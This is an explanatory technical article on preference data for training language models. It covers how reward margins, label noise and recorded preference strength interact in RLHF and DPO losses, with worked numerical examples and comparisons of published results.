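# Weighting preference pairs by reward margin, and what margins reveal about label quality

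## Preference pairs, reward margins and the ways a label can mislead

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Developers use large collections of these pairs to train language models to give answers that people find helpful and safe. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). At first people supplied all the labels, but in many newer datasets an AI judge supplies them.

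Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the method, that comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also cautions that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown. Both responses may be correct, or both wrong. The label also doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. A reward margin estimates this difference, and a trainer can use it to weight pairs, discard them, or question their labels.

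### From picks to scores

The usual bridge from picks to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives the second form. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged. A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

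Nobody observes the rewards, so a trainer fits a reward model to the picks. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. For each pair the trainer computes the reward margin, Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected). Under Bradley–Terry, σ(Δ) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the label the annotator actually gave. Making the observed labels as probable as possible over the whole dataset amounts to minimising the average of

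loss = −log σ(Δ)

The margin is positive when the model ranks the pair as the annotator did, and negative when it ranks the pair the other way.

OpenAI used this loss in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. This saves labour, but the pairs are not independent, because misplacing one response can make several labels wrong.

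If the model fits well, its margins should predict how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by measuring that rate at each size of score gap. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. This is good evidence that margins are meaningful on average, but much weaker evidence about any single label. If a model is perfectly calibrated, about one label in twenty will go against the higher score among pairs whose scores differ by 3. The Bradley–Terry model treats those labels as ordinary variation in human choice, which can occur without anyone making a mistake.

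### The same loss inside a language model

In standard RLHF the finished reward model scores the outputs of a second model, the one that will talk to users, and reinforcement learning nudges that model towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal that RLHF already pursues: earn high reward without drifting far from a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the language model from before preference training. A setting called β controls the price of drifting. The best possible language model π for this goal has an exact formula:

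π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit margin:

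Δ = β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

DPO puts this Δ into the same loss, −log σ(Δ), and trains the language model directly. A response's implicit reward measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. With β at 0.1, if the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 10 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 20, the implicit margin is 3. A margin from a separate reward model is called an explicit margin.

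When training starts from the reference model, the two models are identical at the start, so every implicit margin is zero and carries no information about any pair. Under the formula, the margin can also grow without the chosen response becoming more likely. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses and lowers the rejected one further.

### Which pairs pull hardest

Training adjusts the model in small steps along the gradient of the loss, so the slope of the loss decides how much each pair counts. The derivative of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and therefore

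d/dΔ [−log σ(Δ)] = −(1 − σ(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ)

Each step tries to raise the margin, with a weight of σ(−Δ). That weight is the probability the model currently gives to the opposite of the label. DPO has the same weight, multiplied by β. Three pairs, which will serve as a running example, show what it does:

| Pair | Reward margin Δ | Probability given to the label, σ(Δ) | Loss | Gradient weight, σ(−Δ) |
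|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| C | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Pair C has about twenty times as much influence on training as pair A, even without any explicit weighting. Halving pair C's weight would still leave it with about ten times the influence of pair A.

This weighting helps when the labels are right, because the model has most to learn from the pairs it gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues marked the term in their gradient as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", and found that a version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate. But in *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the weighting aggressive and point out that it can amplify the damage from an incorrect label. On a flipped pair, the gradient step goes in the wrong direction and raises the likelihood of the response that people liked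 less, as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) explains. Pair C gets a weight of 0.95 whether the model has fallen for a polished but false proof in a maths problem or the annotator selected the wrong response by accident.

Pairs like C are not rare. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data and averaged their margins. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean margin, even though the models had been trained on those labels. One pair about how to study for a test had a mean margin of −5.86, which corresponds to a gradient weight above 0.99. Another pair, in which the chosen response refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies an address, had a mean margin of 9.16, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.0001. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored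 common DPO datasets with an independent reward model and also found a "non-negligible" number of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher.

A pair's effect on training depends on the distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses, as well as on the weight σ(−Δ). *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the gradient for the final scoring layer is exactly the product of the weight and this distance. For the rest of the network, the product gives an upper bound, under a smoothness assumption. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradients still grew steadily with distance, so two pairs with a margin of −3 can have very different effects. A correct program and a copy with one fatal bug have almost the same representation, so that pair has a weak effect even while the model ranks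 it wrongly, whereas a refusal paired with a compliant answer has a strong one. A flipped label on two very different responses would have an especially strong effect, because both the weight and the distance would be large.

### Three kinds of misleading label

A flipped label records the opposite of the preference it was meant to record. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, one response answers Canberra and the other Sydney, and the annotator means to pick Canberra but presses the wrong key. A data-processing mistake can flip many labels at once. In Anthropic's data collection, workers on the harmlessness task picked the *more harmful* response, so an engineer who merged those files with the helpfulness data without reversing them would flip every harmlessness label. An attacker could also flip labels on purpose. In all these cases, the trainer would like to reverse the label,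 or to drop the pair if reversing seems too risky.

In a close call, the responses are nearly equal in quality. For example, two summaries of the same email might contain the same facts in a different order, and a careful annotator could label them either way. In a real example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for, and the mean margin is 0.0027. Neither label would be an error, so there is nothing to fix by flipping it. The model should learn that the gap is small, but it can't learn this from a single hard label, because −log σ(Δ) keeps falling however large Δ becomes. It could learn this from two opposite labels on the same pair, because their gradients cancel at Δ = 0. But annotation is expensive, and OpenAI's *Learning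 to summarize from human feedback* (2020) usually collected one label per comparison.

People sometimes even disagree with their own earlier judgments of such pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% where they had answered "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small (the percentages work out to 34 of 46 and 17 of 29), and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. More notably, participants did not prefer the same response again in about a quarter of the comparisons they had first judged "much better".

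Disputed pairs look similar in the data but have a different cause. For example, a user shares a first poem and asks for an opinion. One response frankly lists the poem's faults, and the other is warm and encouraging. Half the annotators find the frank response much better and half find it much worse. Each label accurately records what someone wants, so reversing or dropping it would discard a real preference. The trainer would want to represent the split, perhaps by predicting the share of people on each side or by adapting to the user.

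A single reward per response cannot do that fully. If annotators are evenly divided, the best Bradley–Terry fit is Δ = 0, which is also the right answer for two interchangeable email summaries, so the fit doesn't show how strongly people on each side feel. An uneven split is worse for finding errors. If four annotators in five prefer the frank response, the fitted gap is log 4, or about 1.4, and every minority label has a margin of −1.4. A filter that flags negative margins therefore cannot distinguish honest minority labels from careless mistakes by annotators who hold the majority view.

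### The agreement figures that started the worry

Concern about label quality grew out of a few numbers from 2020 to 2022. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, on a sample of roughly 320 comparisons that they suspected was unusually poor. They had not filtered workers by agreement. Their interface recorded how strong each preference was, but they used this only to discard the weakest answers and weighted all other pairs equally. Later losses use recorded strength. At OpenAI, the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a plain measure of care.

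Wang and colleagues cite the 63% and the 72.6% as evidence that preference data contain "incorrect and ambiguous" pairs. The data probably do contain both, but we can't work out from these figures how many pairs are of each kind. Annotators would agree about 72.6% of the time if every pair had an obvious winner and each annotator independently mislabeled about 16% of them. They would also agree that often if they made no mistakes, but only 45% of pairs had an obvious winner and they chose at random on the other 55%. The same figure would result if people's tastes split about 84 to 16 on every pair. The first dataset would contain flipped labels, the second close calls and the third disputed pairs, and each calls for different treatment.

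OpenAI's earlier summarisation work suggests that disagreement over labels has more than one cause. Its researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Difficulty clearly accounts for part of the disagreement. The higher agreement after discussion is harder to interpret, because people may have changed their answers after noticing an oversight or may have given way to a colleague.

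More recent data look similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, with more agreement on law than on the arts. The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels, and attribute most of their model's remaining error to genuinely ambiguous samples. Neither conclusion is reliable. If each annotator picks the better response 84% of the time, two annotators will agree on about 73% of pairs, but a model that always picks the better response will match 84% of the labels.

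Wang and colleagues read a figure near 70% as partly a sign of bad labels, while the research-report team reads it as a sign of ambiguity. Liang and colleagues cite estimates of 20 to 40% "noise" in preference data, a term they use for both incorrect and ambiguous preferences. Repeated labelling and studies of why annotators disagree can help distinguish the two, but most datasets have a single label per pair, and the only further evidence a trainer can easily get is a margin. The model that produces the margin learned from labels of the same kind, often including the label in question. When the margin contradicts a label, the label may be corrupt, the pair may just be close or disputed, or the model may only be repeating what it had already learned.

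## Recording preference strength and putting it into the loss

An annotator who has just compared two responses usually knows whether one is clearly better or only slightly better, and can record this preference strength with little extra effort. Unlike a reward margin, preference strength doesn't come from a model trained on the same labels, and it could also separate close calls from clear wins. But an annotator who picks the wrong response records a strength for that mistake too, and several of the losses that use strength give the mistake more influence if it is marked as strong.

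### How annotators and AI judges record strength

The simplest way to record preference strength is a verbal scale. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators compared each pair and chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences, but annotators could declare both responses invalid.

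The raw labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.489 on a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements most (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The researchers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three still differed by more than two points, which raised κ to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Much of this rise is automatic, because removing labels that disagree improves agreement. Such filtering is impossible in a dataset with one strength label per pair, so 0.489 is the better guide there.

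Another approach is to rate each response separately and subtract. If the chosen response gets 5 out of 5 and the rejected one gets 2, the strength is 3. The Nvidia annotators rated both responses for helpfulness before comparing them, and the rating differences had a correlation of 0.90 with the direct comparisons. This mostly shows that the annotators were consistent with themselves, because the same people gave both answers in one sitting. Ratings also miss small differences. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training on the direct comparisons also worked better than training on comparisons derived from the ratings, though for reward models the advantage was less than one point on the main benchmark.

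AI judges can supply ratings far more cheaply. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of about 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 rated responses from 1 to 10. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 6% of UltraFeedback's pairs have tied ratings and another 36% have ratings at most one point apart. For the tied pairs, the ratings give no reason to call either response "chosen". The paper also uses Reddit vote counts as a human measure of preference strength, although votes also depend on how many people saw a comment.

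In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) have the annotator compare two labelled pairs and decide which preference is stronger, instead of giving either one a number. One pair might be the Canberra and Sydney answers, and the other the two summaries of the same email. The method draws on research showing that people compare things more reliably than they rate them. However, judging which of two preferences is stronger, across unrelated prompts, is a different and probably harder task, and no humans did it in these experiments.

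GPT-4.1 judged which preference was stronger in random pairings of UltraFeedback preferences. It declared a tie in 7.9% of cases. In the rest, it agreed with the order implied by the rating gaps 75.4% of the time. If GPT-4.1 and the ratings made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 86% of the time. But both come from language models, so they probably share some mistakes, and the true accuracy could be lower.

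### Losses that use strength

Lambert notes that most developers discard preference strength and train only on which response won, and that no method of using strength has become standard. The main methods differ in where strength enters the formula. In the table, Δ is again the reward margin, and m is a number representing strength.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight | Margin at which the push stops |
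|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | σ(−Δ) | None |
| Target margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | σ(m − Δ) | None |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | m · σ(−Δ) | None |
| Soft label | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | p − σ(Δ) | log(p/(1 − p)) |
| Ordinal, for a level between thresholds a and b | −log[σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ)] | σ(b − Δ) − σ(Δ − a) | (a + b)/2 |

*Llama 2* subtracts a **target margin** m from the reward margin inside the loss, with a larger m for pairs that annotators rated as more distinct. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better" and fell to 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker levels. A pair with m = 3 produces the same gradient at a reward margin of 3 as a pair with m = 0 does at a reward margin of 0.

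Adding a target margin to the loss also changes what a fitted margin means. Suppose 90% of labels favour one response in a large group of similar pairs. Under the plain loss, the best-fitting margin is log 9, or 2.2, and σ(2.2) is 90%, which matches the share of labels. With a target of 3 on every pair, the best fit is about 5.1. Now σ(Δ) is 99.4%, although still only 90% of labels favour that response, and each minority label has a margin of −5.1. A trainer who later reads margins as probabilities, or uses a fixed cutoff to flag suspect labels, needs to know which loss produced them.

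**Scaled loss.** Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead put m outside the logarithm, with values of 1, 2 and 3. This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair in the dataset three times. It doesn't shift the best fit within a group of equally strong labels, so the 90% group still ends at 2.2. Some papers call this a "margin" loss too. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, describe it as margin-based and label their version "DPO-margin-gt-scaled". The two losses can be distinguished by whether the formula has a target margin inside σ or a scaling factor outside it.

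Both methods require someone to convert verbal labels into numbers, and a label such as "much better" doesn't determine which number to use. A developer could replace 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 10, which would give the strongest labels ten times the weight of the weakest.

A **soft label** sets the training target to a probability p below 1. The slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero at a margin of Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). That margin is 1.1 for p = 0.75 and 2.9 for p = 0.95. If the margin goes higher, gradient descent lowers it. A single soft label can therefore teach a model that a gap is small.

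The difficulty is choosing p. Kim and colleagues set p = σ(γm), where m is the gap between two ratings and γ is a tuned constant. With this p, the formula for the best margin gives γm, which is why they call the method margin matching. In their example, ratings of 10 and 1 give a p of 0.95, while ratings of 10 and 7 give about 0.7.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) interpret p as the share of people who prefer a response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Their theory assumes that annotators' labels, on average, equal the true share. But a preference can be widely shared and still weak. If two answers are identical except that one has a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, but only slightly. A label of 0.75 describes the strength of that preference well but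 understates the share of people who hold it. An annotator who follows the proposed guideline would have to mark this pair "better", and would be predicting other people's votes instead of reporting a preference.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, argue that all these numbers are arbitrary and learn them from the data with ordinal regression. Their model divides the range of possible margins into intervals, one for each level of the scale. A small margin falls in the "about equal" interval, a larger one in "slightly better", and so on. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds between intervals together to maximize the probability of the recorded levels. The thresholds need a penalty on their size, because otherwise a model that has fitted every pair correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds in proportion, without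 limit.

For a middle level, the loss stops pushing Δ up once it reaches the midpoint between the two thresholds. The top level has no upper threshold, so b is infinite and the loss becomes −log σ(Δ − a), which is the target-margin loss with a learned target. For labels recorded as "much better", which matter most for this section, the ordinal method is therefore much closer to *Llama 2*'s heuristic than its derivation suggests.

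**Preference over preferences.** Chittepu and colleagues also use a target-margin loss. For each comparison of two pairs, the loss is −log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak), so the target for the stronger pair is the model's current margin on the weaker one. They block the gradient through Δ_weak because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also limit the target to a fixed range and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model, since the loss can otherwise diverge.

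### A worked comparison

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compare three of the losses at a few sample margins. The next table uses their figures for a pair recorded as "much better" (m = 3) and adds the gradient weight in brackets.

| Reward margin Δ | Plain loss | Target-margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| +1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
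| −1 | 1.31 (0.73) | 4.02 (0.98) | 3.94 (2.19) |
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

They point to the second row, where the model already ranks the pair correctly but the target-margin loss is 2.13, more than twice the scaled loss. They argue that such a high loss could push the model away from a correct prediction, but training on either loss pushes the margin further in the correct direction. The gradient weights are also almost the same, at 0.88 for the target-margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss.

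The two losses differ mainly in the first and last rows. At +3, the target-margin loss still gives pairs a weight of 0.50, so it keeps training the model on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. At −3, the scaled loss gives pairs almost three times the weight that either of the other losses does, which is useful if the label is right and the model is badly wrong.

### When a flipped label is recorded as "much better"

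Suppose the annotator of the Canberra pair mixes up the two columns and rates the Sydney answer much better. The mistake reverses the direction of the preference but leaves its strength unchanged. This kind of slip is most damaging on easy pairs because they have the highest recorded strength.

If the model correctly scores Canberra 3 points higher, the flipped label has a reward margin of −3. The damage depends on the size of this pair's gradient relative to those of ordinary, correct pairs, because adjusting the learning rate can cancel any overall change of scale. The table below compares the flipped label with a correct "slightly better" label at a margin of 0, using m = 3 and m = 1 for the two strengths, and soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75.

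| Loss | Weight of flipped "much better" label | Weight of correct "slightly better" label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Target margin | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| Scaled | 2.86 | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| Soft label | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

The scaled loss triples the flipped label's advantage over the correct one. If "much better" counted for 10 instead of 3, the ratio between the two would be 19. The soft label also raises this ratio, but it does so by weakening the correct label.

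The target-margin loss does its harm later in training, though it looks mild in this comparison because its weight can never exceed 1. If the model starts to fit the flipped label and the pair's margin rises from −3 to +3, the plain weight falls to 0.05, the scaled weight falls to 0.14, and the soft label no longer pushes the margin up. The target-margin weight is still 0.50, so training keeps pushing the model toward Sydney long after it has learned to prefer that wrong answer. The ordinal loss does the same at its top level, with the learned threshold in place of 3.

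Preference over preferences favours strong labels through sampling. It pairs preferences at random, and only the stronger one in each comparison receives a gradient. With the default of two comparisons per preference in the dataset, the strongest preferences receive about four updates each, while the weakest receive almost none. A flipped label that an AI judge rates as a clear win would be among the preferences updated most often.

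The scaled loss can reduce or increase the influence of flipped labels across a dataset, depending on where the errors are. Suppose half the labels are "slightly better", with a flip rate of 20%, and half are "much better", with a flip rate of 5%. The overall flip rate is 12.5%, but after weighting the two groups by 1 and 3, flipped labels hold only 8.75% of the total weight. If both groups had a flip rate of 12.5%, that share would stay at 12.5%, and if strong labels had more errors than weak ones, weighting would raise it above the overall flip rate.

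### Are errors rarer among strong labels?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that people seldom get the direction wrong when one response is much better, and give this as a reason to expect the scaled loss to resist annotation errors. They offer no measurements, but the idea is plausible and some indirect evidence supports it.

The largest body of data comes from *Llama 2*, which reports how often Meta's reward models agreed with held-out human labels at each strength:

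| Reward model and test labels | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety labels | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness labels | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, helpfulness labels | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

Agreement falls steadily as preference strength falls. However, the last two rows differ by 16 points in the first column even though they use the same labels, so a reward model's disagreement with a label often reflects a weak model rather than an annotator's error.

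The model agrees with 94.3% of the strongest safety labels. If the flipped labels are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, no more than about 6% of these labels can be flipped, because even a perfect model would disagree with every flipped label. The same reasoning allows up to 45% of the weakest safety labels to be flipped, but that limit is too loose to show that they contain more flips, since close calls would produce the same low agreement. Both limits fail if the model has learned the errors in the labels, for example because the same data-processing bug affected the training and test sets.

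Human comparisons show the same pattern. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more often on pairs whose responses were more distinct. In the small repeat study described earlier, people who judged the same pair twice were somewhat more consistent when their first answer was "much better". In the Nvidia data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of this gap came from "slightly better" labels. If presentation order caused the gap, then order mainly affects weak labels. But the researchers also mention that the second response may have come from a stronger model more often.

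The same dataset also shows that annotators can be confident about a winner that others reject. The researchers dropped one pair in ten because even the three most similar labels differed by more than two points. On their scale, which runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, labels can differ that much only if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them answered "better" or "much better". Some of these labels may be slips, and others may reflect real differences in taste. A dataset with one annotator per pair would contain the same confident labels but wouldn't show that other annotators disagreed.

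The combined evidence makes it likely that hesitation, fatigue and small biases corrupt weak labels more often than strong ones. It provides little information about mistakes unrelated to how difficult the comparison is. A swapped column or a badly merged file flips strong and weak labels alike, and an attacker who can choose the recorded strength would have a strong incentive to choose the highest.

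### Which loss works best?

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2024. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which the model should score the better response higher. The plain and target-margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the plain loss scored 92.7%, the target-margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%. A further adjustment raised the scaled model to 94.1%, the highest score on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

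These gains are small, and the researchers chose among several saved versions of each model by RewardBench score, so differences of about a point are hard to trust. The advantage also disappeared when they used the same three losses in DPO. On Arena Hard, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, the plain, target-margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainties of nearly 3 points either way. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar test, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0.

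One reason may be a mismatch of units. The target-margin version of DPO used a β of 0.001, so an implicit margin of 3 requires the log-probability gap between the two responses to shift by 3,000. That target is effectively out of reach, so the gradient weight stays close to its starting value, which is 0.95 for the strongest labels and 0.73 for the weakest. The loss then does little more than reweight the data by mild, fixed amounts.

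Afsharrad and colleagues tested more losses on smaller models, using HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. Their average RewardBench scores show how much the ranking depends on the model:

| Dataset and base model | Target margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
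| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

The ordinal loss has the best average, at 78.5, and scores highest in three of the six settings. The scaled loss beats the target margin in five of the six. But each score comes from a single training run, and the soft label ranks last on one model and first on another. The table has no column for the plain loss, which ignores preference strength, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods improves on it.

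In a separate analysis with the Llama model, the researchers compared the plain and ordinal losses on RewardBench. The plain loss produced 433 ranking errors and the ordinal loss 282, and the average size of the margin on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. The plain model has no such constraint, so its margins may be larger on right and wrong answers alike. The error count is also hard to reconcile with the main results, since 282 errors in 2,985 comparisons would be an accuracy of 90.6%.

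Recorded strength contains a modest signal that a model can learn. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best of the reward models trained with the other losses and given thresholds afterwards scored 16.1% and 48.7%. In the dataset as a whole, always guessing "about equal" would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level for about 55%.

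A noise test by Afsharrad and colleagues suggests that fine detail in the strength labels hardly matters for ranking. When they randomly moved every training label up or down by one level, the ordinal model's RewardBench average went from 84.3 to 84.6. A shift of one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but not a win into a loss. Replacing labels with random ones can reverse a preference, and it lowered the average to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7 with half replaced. The team didn't test the other losses under the same noise, so the results don't show that the ordinal loss is more robust.

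The evidence for soft labels is also mixed. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B and used GPT-4 to grade its answers on MT-bench, which has a 10-point scale. On the Reddit data, the model scored 6.84 before preference training, 6.49 after ordinary DPO, and 7.23 with soft labels. On UltraFeedback, soft labels raised the score only from 7.40 to 7.53, which is probably within the noise. When they trained ordinary DPO without the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs that had tied ratings, the score dropped to 6.93, yet removing 65% of the pairs gave 7.07. It would be strange if losing a few ties hurt more than losing most of the dataset. Soft labels improved calibration more clearly. On a set of older human preference data, they halved the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10.

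Liu and colleagues found larger gains, but in a simulation. They used a strong reward model to generate labels with two, three or five levels, and trained small models on each. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% for two levels to 80.2% for three and 81.0% for five. The simulated labels were built to satisfy the assumption of Liu and colleagues' theory, and the two-level labels contained random reversals that were largely absent from the finer ones. The experiment therefore shows what strength labels could add if annotators used the scale exactly as intended.

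Chittepu and colleagues found a ranking of the methods that conflicts with Nvidia's. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with several versions of DPO, and used a separate reward model to compare each version's answers with those of plain DPO. The target-margin version, which used rating gaps as targets, won 61.3% of the time. The scaled version won only 53.7%, and preference over preferences won 62.4%. Preference over preferences had twice as many training steps, but giving the other methods the same number didn't close the gap.

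The advantage grew when GPT-4.1 supplied the strength comparisons for a subset of 5,000 pairs. Preference over preferences then won 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the target margin and 50.7% for scaling. But it ranked held-out pairs slightly less accurately than scaling did, at 63.0% compared with 64.0%. A variant that gave every preference the same number of comparisons reached 80.0% accuracy on the full dataset, compared with 71.2% for plain DPO. Its accuracy rose slightly further when coin flips replaced the strength comparisons, so the gain came from how the training set was built, not from information about strength.

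Meta's use of preference strength changed as its models grew. *Llama 2* reports that the target margin improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin term from the loss for Llama 3 because the improvement had diminished with scale. Annotators still recorded four levels of strength, but according to Liu and colleagues, Meta treated the top two as equal and discarded every pair from the bottom two.

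## Deciding whether to favour large or small margins

Meta discarded every pair from the two weakest levels of preference, assuming that small differences make poor training data. Most preference datasets have no strength labels, but a trainer can instead drop pairs that a model scores closely. Other researchers give small-margin pairs extra weight because they think the model has most left to learn from them. Both groups report better models. They often measure different margins and make different assumptions about why a margin is small.

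### How rating-gap filtering works

The trainer scores both responses with a reward model or an AI judge, subtracts one score from the other, and either drops every pair whose gap is below a threshold or sorts the pairs by gap and keeps a fixed share from the top. Suppose the two email summaries score 8 and 7, while the Canberra and Sydney answers score 9 and 2. With a threshold of 2, the trainer keeps only the Canberra pair. A fixed share is easier to reuse across scoring models with different scales, but it removes the same fraction of pairs however clean or noisy the data are.

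Filtering on the signed gap can remove mislabelled pairs that filtering on the absolute gap keeps. If someone flips the Canberra label, the chosen response scores 7 points less than the rejected one, so only the signed filter drops the pair. If 10% of all labels are flipped at random, about 10% of the labels that survive an absolute filter will be flipped. The two filters are identical when the same model supplied both the scores and the labels, because the margins can't be negative.

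Another, soft form keeps every pair in the dataset but gives each its own weight or target margin. These enter the loss in the same places as recorded preference strength, but they come from a model's scores.

### Large explicit margins or small implicit ones

One reason to favour large reward margins is that the labels agree with the scores more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the scores are well calibrated, 38% of labels go against the higher-scoring response when the margin is 0.5, and only 5% do when it is 3. A reason to favour small margins is that the gradient is already weak on pairs with large implicit margins, so further training on them changes little.

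Both arguments can be right, because the first is about explicit margins and the second is about implicit ones. But Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that they often lead to opposite decisions. If both margins are large, the pair should be kept according to the first argument and dropped according to the second. If both are small, the decisions are reversed.

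Their compromise is a score called alignment potential, which estimates how much the language model still has to change on a pair. In DPO's theory, a fully trained model's implicit margin equals the explicit margin, so the obvious estimate is the explicit margin minus the implicit one. The first three rows below are invented, and the last is a real pair on which the reward model scored a wrong answer higher.

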